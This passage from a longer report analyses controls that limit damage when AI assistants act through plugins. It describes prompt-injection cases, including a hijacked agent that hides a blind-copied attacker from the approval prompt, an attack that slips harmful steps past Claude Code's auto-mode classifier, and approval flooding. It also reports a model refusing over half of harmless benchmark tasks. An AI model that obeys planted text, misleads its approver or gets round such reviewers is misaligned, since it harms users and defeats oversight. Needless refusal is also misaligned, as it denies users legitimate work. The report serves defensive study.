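The totals don't include the customers' reactions. A shop that sees a 15% discount might place a larger order or lower its own prices. The wholesaler can send a corrected invoice, but must then either honour the discount on the new order or argue with a customer who acted in good faith.

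If the instruction had deleted the 200 customer records instead, the workflow would have had no false discounts to copy. Assuming it didn't copy the deletions either, the billing system would have kept charging the right prices. Staff could have restored all 200 records from the backup. Without the backup, the deletion would have been the worse attack, because staff would have had to rebuild 200 whole records rather than correct one field in each.

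## Which controls limit the damage

Several controls could have stopped the wholesaler's assistant from changing 200 discounts, or made the change easier to reverse. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the problem "excessive agency". Its 2025 guidance for applications built on language models gives three causes: unneeded functions, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without a check. OWASP recommends narrower actions and permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and authorisation checks in the connected service, so that the model doesn't decide what it may do.

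### Narrower grants

A narrow grant limits what an attacker can do, whatever the method of attack. If a token carries only a read scope, the service should refuse to delete anything, whether the request comes from a thief or from a model that has followed planted text. The PocketOS deletion shows the danger of a broad grant, because the token could do far more than manage web domains, the only purpose for which the founder had created it. Narrow grants take longer to set up, and users can create them only if the service offers separate scopes.

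Companies can also limit which actions an app exposes. OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces enable all of an app's read actions, all of its write actions, or individual actions. Enabling both groups also turns on a setting that automatically enables any action the developer adds later. Administrators can change this setting to automatically enable only new read actions, or to hold every new action for review.

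This setting matters because plugins change often. When Dropbox added destructive actions to its plugin, employees at companies that enabled new actions automatically could have received them before anyone at the company reviewed them. Reviewing each new action first is safer but takes time, and employees may have to wait for useful features. Automatically enabling only new read actions is a reasonable compromise, but a new read action can still bring a stranger's text into the session.

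Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. They don't help against planted text, because the host fetches a new token whenever it needs one. They also give little protection if the thief steals the long-lived refresh token.

A user who suspects a theft has to disconnect the account. Choosing a stricter approval setting in ChatGPT isn't enough because, according to OpenAI, changing an app's permission doesn't revoke access the user has already granted.

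### Removing actions that a task doesn't need

A permission that suits one request may be too broad for the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in skills, the instructions and scripts that a plugin package can contain. One real skill, "deep-work", records a user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. When the user asks for the chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect network settings and command history to send out.

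SkillScope works in three steps:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and code into one graph of actions and marks those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates requests that a user might make and replays the skill with a marked action removed. The action is excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it.
3. It rewrites the skill so that the excessive action runs only when a request calls for it.

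Wu and colleagues ran the first two steps on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. They marked 8,328 as suspicious and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills. In a separate test of the third step, 88.56% fewer excessive actions ran after the rewriting, and every legitimate task tested still worked.

The 9.6% may be too high. The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of which had excessive actions. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. That works out to catching 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagging 6 of the 100 clean ones. Clean skills are far more common in a marketplace, so false alarms make up a larger share of flagged skills there. If the error rates were the same, the true share of skills with excessive actions would be about 4%. Six false alarms are too few for a precise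 estimate, but the 9.6% is best read as an upper figure.

SkillScope can catch a malicious or carelessly written skill before anyone installs it, as long as the behaviour is visible in the skill's files or during the replay. It can't detect what a remote plugin server does with a request. A marketplace would also have to repeat the analysis whenever a developer updated a skill.

Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, proposes setting permissions for each message. The user's device attaches the current permissions to the message, based on factors such as whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. The server checks them before running any action. In Chan's example, a user asks for a recipe, and the recipe's web page contains an instruction to email the user's password. The attached permissions allow fetching a page but not sending email, so the server refuses to send it.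 If the user had asked the assistant to email the recipe to a friend, the planted instruction could have used the same permission. Chan acknowledges that the method can't stop the misuse of actions the current permissions allow.

### Limits on the values in a call

Limiting the values an action accepts can help even when the task needs that action. OpenAI's "parameter constraints" let Enterprise administrators restrict what the model puts in each field of an action. For example, an administrator can let the model send emails or share files only within the company's domain. The rules work outside the model, but the model can read them in advance, so it can explain a restriction to the user instead of failing.

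A constraint can also limit what the model reads. OpenAI's examples include an email search that returns only messages from approved senders and a GitHub action that reads only the organisation's own repositories. These rules stop many strangers from planting text in the session, which protects every other action in it.

OpenAI hasn't published measurements of how many attacks the constraints stop. As designed, a domain rule would block a theft like Rehberger's if the data were sent by email, but it would have allowed AgentForger's fraudulent messages to colleagues. It also wouldn't have protected the wholesaler, because 15% is an ordinary discount. A 10% cap on discounts would have worked, but someone would have had to think of it and make exceptions for customers with better terms.

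ROPE, a research system, checks where a value came from instead of comparing it with a fixed list. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a paper on agent defences, ROPE allows sensitive values only if they come from the user, a source the user has authorised or an authoritative record. An assistant using ROPE could pay a new supplier whose account number the user had typed, but not one whose number appeared in an unexpected email. Authorised sources are the weak point, because the user might authorise a forged email without realising it is forged.

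Limits on values stop some attacks that use planted text and some mistakes by the user or the model. They don't stop someone who uses a stolen token to call the service directly, unless the service enforces the same limits.

### What ChatGPT's approval settings cover

In June 2026 OpenAI told companies that ChatGPT requires user confirmation before it carries out external write actions. By August, OpenAI's help page listed four settings, and only the two strictest, "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", still required confirmation for every change. OpenAI labels the loosest setting, "Allow all actions", as carrying elevated risk.

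The June document isn't entirely consistent either. After the statement about write actions, it describes workspace settings that let ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions, or that allow broader use. A company should check its own settings before relying on that statement. It should check any workspace agents separately, because their safety settings differ from the app's.

Anthropic puts some of the responsibility on developers. Its directory policy says plugins for finance, law, medicine and insurance must not enable irreversible or high-consequence actions without explicit user confirmation. The rule is sensible for those fields, but Yao and colleagues found that very few plugin servers in the public registry prompt a person for approval before a destructive action, so Anthropic would have to check that developers follow it.

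### Whether people read the prompts

Approval works only if people pay attention, and the best recent data on agents suggest that they often don't. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading.

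An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

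The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. They were also reviewing computer commands, which are harder to read than an email and its recipient. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make it look ordinary.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people read plans and are willing to refuse them.

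Browser warnings have had similarly mixed results. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but about a third of Firefox's. They ignored a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. The design and subject of a warning can therefore greatly affect whether users heed it, so a low catch rate for one kind of prompt doesn't mean that all prompts are useless.

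Confirmation prompts also take time and can defeat the purpose of an assistant. Wojciech, a user on Zapier's forum, complained that confirming every action was unproductive. He wanted an assistant he could use in the car, where he couldn't type. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) makes a similar point about companies, saying that the person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

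Many users turn permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Adding more prompts might mean that fewer people read each one, which is a problem for proposals such as Yao and colleagues' rule that every host should ask unless an action is labeled safe.

One alternative is to ask for the user's approval only before the actions that matter most. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific work where agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. These rules would have guarded against two of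 the changes in the AgentForger attack, in which the builder weakened an approval setting and scheduled a recurring agent. Nobody has measured whether users of the platform pay more attention to the remaining prompts.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many people will use plugins without approving each action.

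In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. Adding manual approval would have blocked only 6 more.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted text, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves seem to account for most of the result. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

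Rehberger had much more success by targeting auto mode directly. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Rehberger says his attack, which hid the harmful step inside something that looked routine, works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked Claude's attempts to stop the harmful code. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

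Anthropic develops auto mode and benefits if users accept it, but it published enough detail to make the comparison useful. Its evidence supports replacing prompts that people barely read, but doesn't show that an automatic reviewer is good enough for payments or permission changes, which a careful person might be asked to approve only a few times a week.

### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

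Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the approval prompt is misleading. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The hijacked agent blind-copies the attacker, then describes the email accurately but omits the attacker from the recipients. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the user cannot see the extra recipient.

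In the researchers' solution, a separate program writes the approval prompt instead of the agent. The program works out the exact effect of the call and describes it on an approval card, which the user signs with a passkey on their phone. It then runs only the call it has stored, so the agent can't change the recipient after approval. European rules for online payments similarly tie each approval code to a particular amount and payee.

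Kodathala and colleagues tested the cards on 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the separate program's card. Across all the attacks, the cards raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder the researchers had left in the test. No people took part, so these results don't show how often a tired employee would notice the extra recipient.

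The researchers also examined ten systems that developers use to run agents. In four of the eight where they could check, an action could still change after it was approved. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. Flooding also succeeded against their own design in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver.

A reviewer's rejection can also fail to stop an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows on the automation platform n8n that carried out the protected action after the reviewer chose "Reject". In the same audit, 7 of 300 approved actions remained unfinished.

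An approval can also go out of date. Suppose a manager approves payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the supplier for suspected fraud. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one execution and to the state of the data when it was given. Blocking the supplier cancels the approval, so the manager has to review the payment again.

None of these repairs helps if the harm isn't visible in the action itself. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions partway through a task and later asks to send "report.csv" to an approved auditor. The action, the recipient and the file name all look normal, and only the earlier steps show why the file shouldn't go out. The paper therefore proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the steps, compared with what the user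 originally allowed. A full log would contain the same evidence, but few people would read it.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, doesn't depend on a person or a model spotting the attack. It builds on an idea of Willison's and divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which actions to take and in what order.
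2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the actions.
3. If the program needs something from an email or web page, a "quarantined" model reads the text and extracts it. This model can't call any actions.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each action, the software checks those labels against a set of rules and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him about a meeting. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends Bob a message. A planted instruction to delete the channel has no effect, because the program contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. But a different planted instruction might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then send the message to the wrong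 person unless a rule stopped it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation without any rules for the final check. They ran 949 attacks on each model in a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
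| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL almost eliminated these attacks, but most of the improvement came from two older models. The strongest models had little room to improve, at least against attacks that have been public since 2024. The table doesn't show how they would perform against new attacks designed for them. Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect caution, since it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark.

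The attacks that still worked all exploited the same gap. One agent treated a web page as untrusted but included its text in a request to a second agent, which read the whole request as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending outside data separately from instructions, and after that, no attack succeeded.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the model had to write its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant can check the calendar after reading in an email that a meeting has moved, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it.

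Other tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which writes a narrow set of permissions from the user's request and enforces them during the task, let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. SecureClaw is a competing system, and the researchers had to adapt the other two to run them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar pattern on newly written attacks. CaMeL cut the success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. Many companies would choose another defence in that test, which let through 7.5% of attacks but completed 90% of tasks.

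CaMeL's protection also depends heavily on its rules when an attacker plants false data instead of an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 such attacks, which succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with its normal rules. A strict version, which also tracks how outside data influences the program's choices, stopped them all. Writing complete rules for a real company would be much harder than for a benchmark.

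The design may not suit agents that run computer commands. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent on such agents, and neither clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut completed tasks by roughly two thirds or more on three of the four models with results. Both controls were adapted for the study, so the original systems might have done better. But a single command line can do almost anything, which makes it hard to write a useful rule for it.

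Having the whole plan in advance also allows CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, to check it before any action runs. If a company requires approval before disconnecting a computer from its network, the software can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and return it to the model for correction. Without this check, the assistant might spend an hour on the task and change several records before the rule stops it. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to consider every path the program could take.

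### Undoing an action

Some wrongful actions will get past all of these controls. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, so an assistant could act first and let the user check afterwards. Its open-source system had two protections. "Undo" reverses an action, for example by deleting a Slack message or restoring an email from a copy made before deletion. When an action can't be undone, "damage confinement" limits in advance what the assistant may do. A user might let it order a pizza but not use a bank account.

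Undo suits honest mistakes that the user notices quickly. It is weaker against an attacker, who can choose an action that can't be undone or make a change that nobody notices. Patil and colleagues noted that a sent email can't be recalled once a short time has passed. Undo also requires storage for the old versions and enough access to restore them.

More recent systems tend to combine undo with a check before the action. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, a person approves each document an agent proposes to save and can reverse the save later. *Guarded Commits* (2026) withholds the credential for an irreversible step until a valid approval for it is recorded. Unlike with most approval prompts, an agent that skips the approval cannot take the step.

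Staging holds an action before it becomes final, giving people another chance to notice a problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests three levels: routine actions run at once, medium-risk actions can be cancelled for about 30 seconds, and high-risk actions wait for approval. Thirty seconds may be enough to catch an email to the wrong person while the user is watching. It would not have helped the wholesaler, whose employee noticed the error three hours later. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is much more useful for mistakes noticed that late, but would be impractical for most messages and payments.

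### Approval, better models or enforced rules

Researchers and companies disagree about which of these controls to rely on most. The argument for human approval is that only the user knows what they want. A rule can check that a flight costs less than €1,000, and a model can estimate whether the dates are right, but neither can detect that the user has changed their mind about the trip. Approval also leaves a person responsible for the decision. However, most of the 15 systems with approval steps in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for every command or call, which is the kind of question people seem to answer worst.

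Models are quickly getting better at resisting injection. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's injection tests. A better model also does ordinary work better, whereas blocking can only prevent bad calls, so even a perfect block would have left the models failing many of SudoBench's pairs. But Rehberger's attack on auto mode shows that a good average score can be very misleading when someone looks for a weakness in one product.

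Enforced rules hold even if an attacker deceives the assistant. If an assistant can pay only approved accounts, even a convincing planted email can't make it pay any other account. These rules are more practical when the work is predictable. A list of approved payees is easy to maintain, but nobody can list in advance everyone a salesperson might need to email.

The evidence favours rules for actions whose proper targets are known, including many of the most damaging ones, such as paying suppliers, sharing files outside the company and changing permissions. Ordinary correspondence has to depend more on the model, with an automatic reviewer as a second check. Human approval works best for plans and rare, important actions, and worst when people have to approve one command after another.

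None of these controls stops a thief with a stolen token, or the operator of a hostile plugin who misuses the user's credentials, because neither has to go through the host. Even CaMeL treats the descriptions of available actions as trusted input when it generates a plan, so the operator of a hostile plugin could plant instructions there. The table shows how much each control helps if it works as designed.

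| Control | Stolen token | Planted text | Hostile plugin | Tricked user | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scopes and few exposed actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Only if the user can't widen the grant | Longer setup |
| Short-lived tokens | Shortens the attack | No | No | No | More frequent renewal |
| SkillScope's analysis | No | Removes some unneeded actions | Finds excess actions visible in a skill's files | Before installation only | Repeated checks after updates |
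| Limits on values, set in the host | No | Blocks values outside the rules | Only for calls through the host | Yes, if an administrator sets the rules | Rules to write and maintain |
| Human approval | No | If the person notices | Only for calls through the host | Weak | Interruptions and fatigue |
| Automatic review | No | Usually, but targeted attacks can succeed | Only for calls through the host | Not measured | Some blocked work |
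| CaMeL | No | Protects the plan; values need rules | Covers results but not action descriptions | No | Fewer completed tasks |
| Undo, delays and backups | Repairs some changes | Repairs some changes | Repairs some changes | Repairs some changes | Storage and waiting time |
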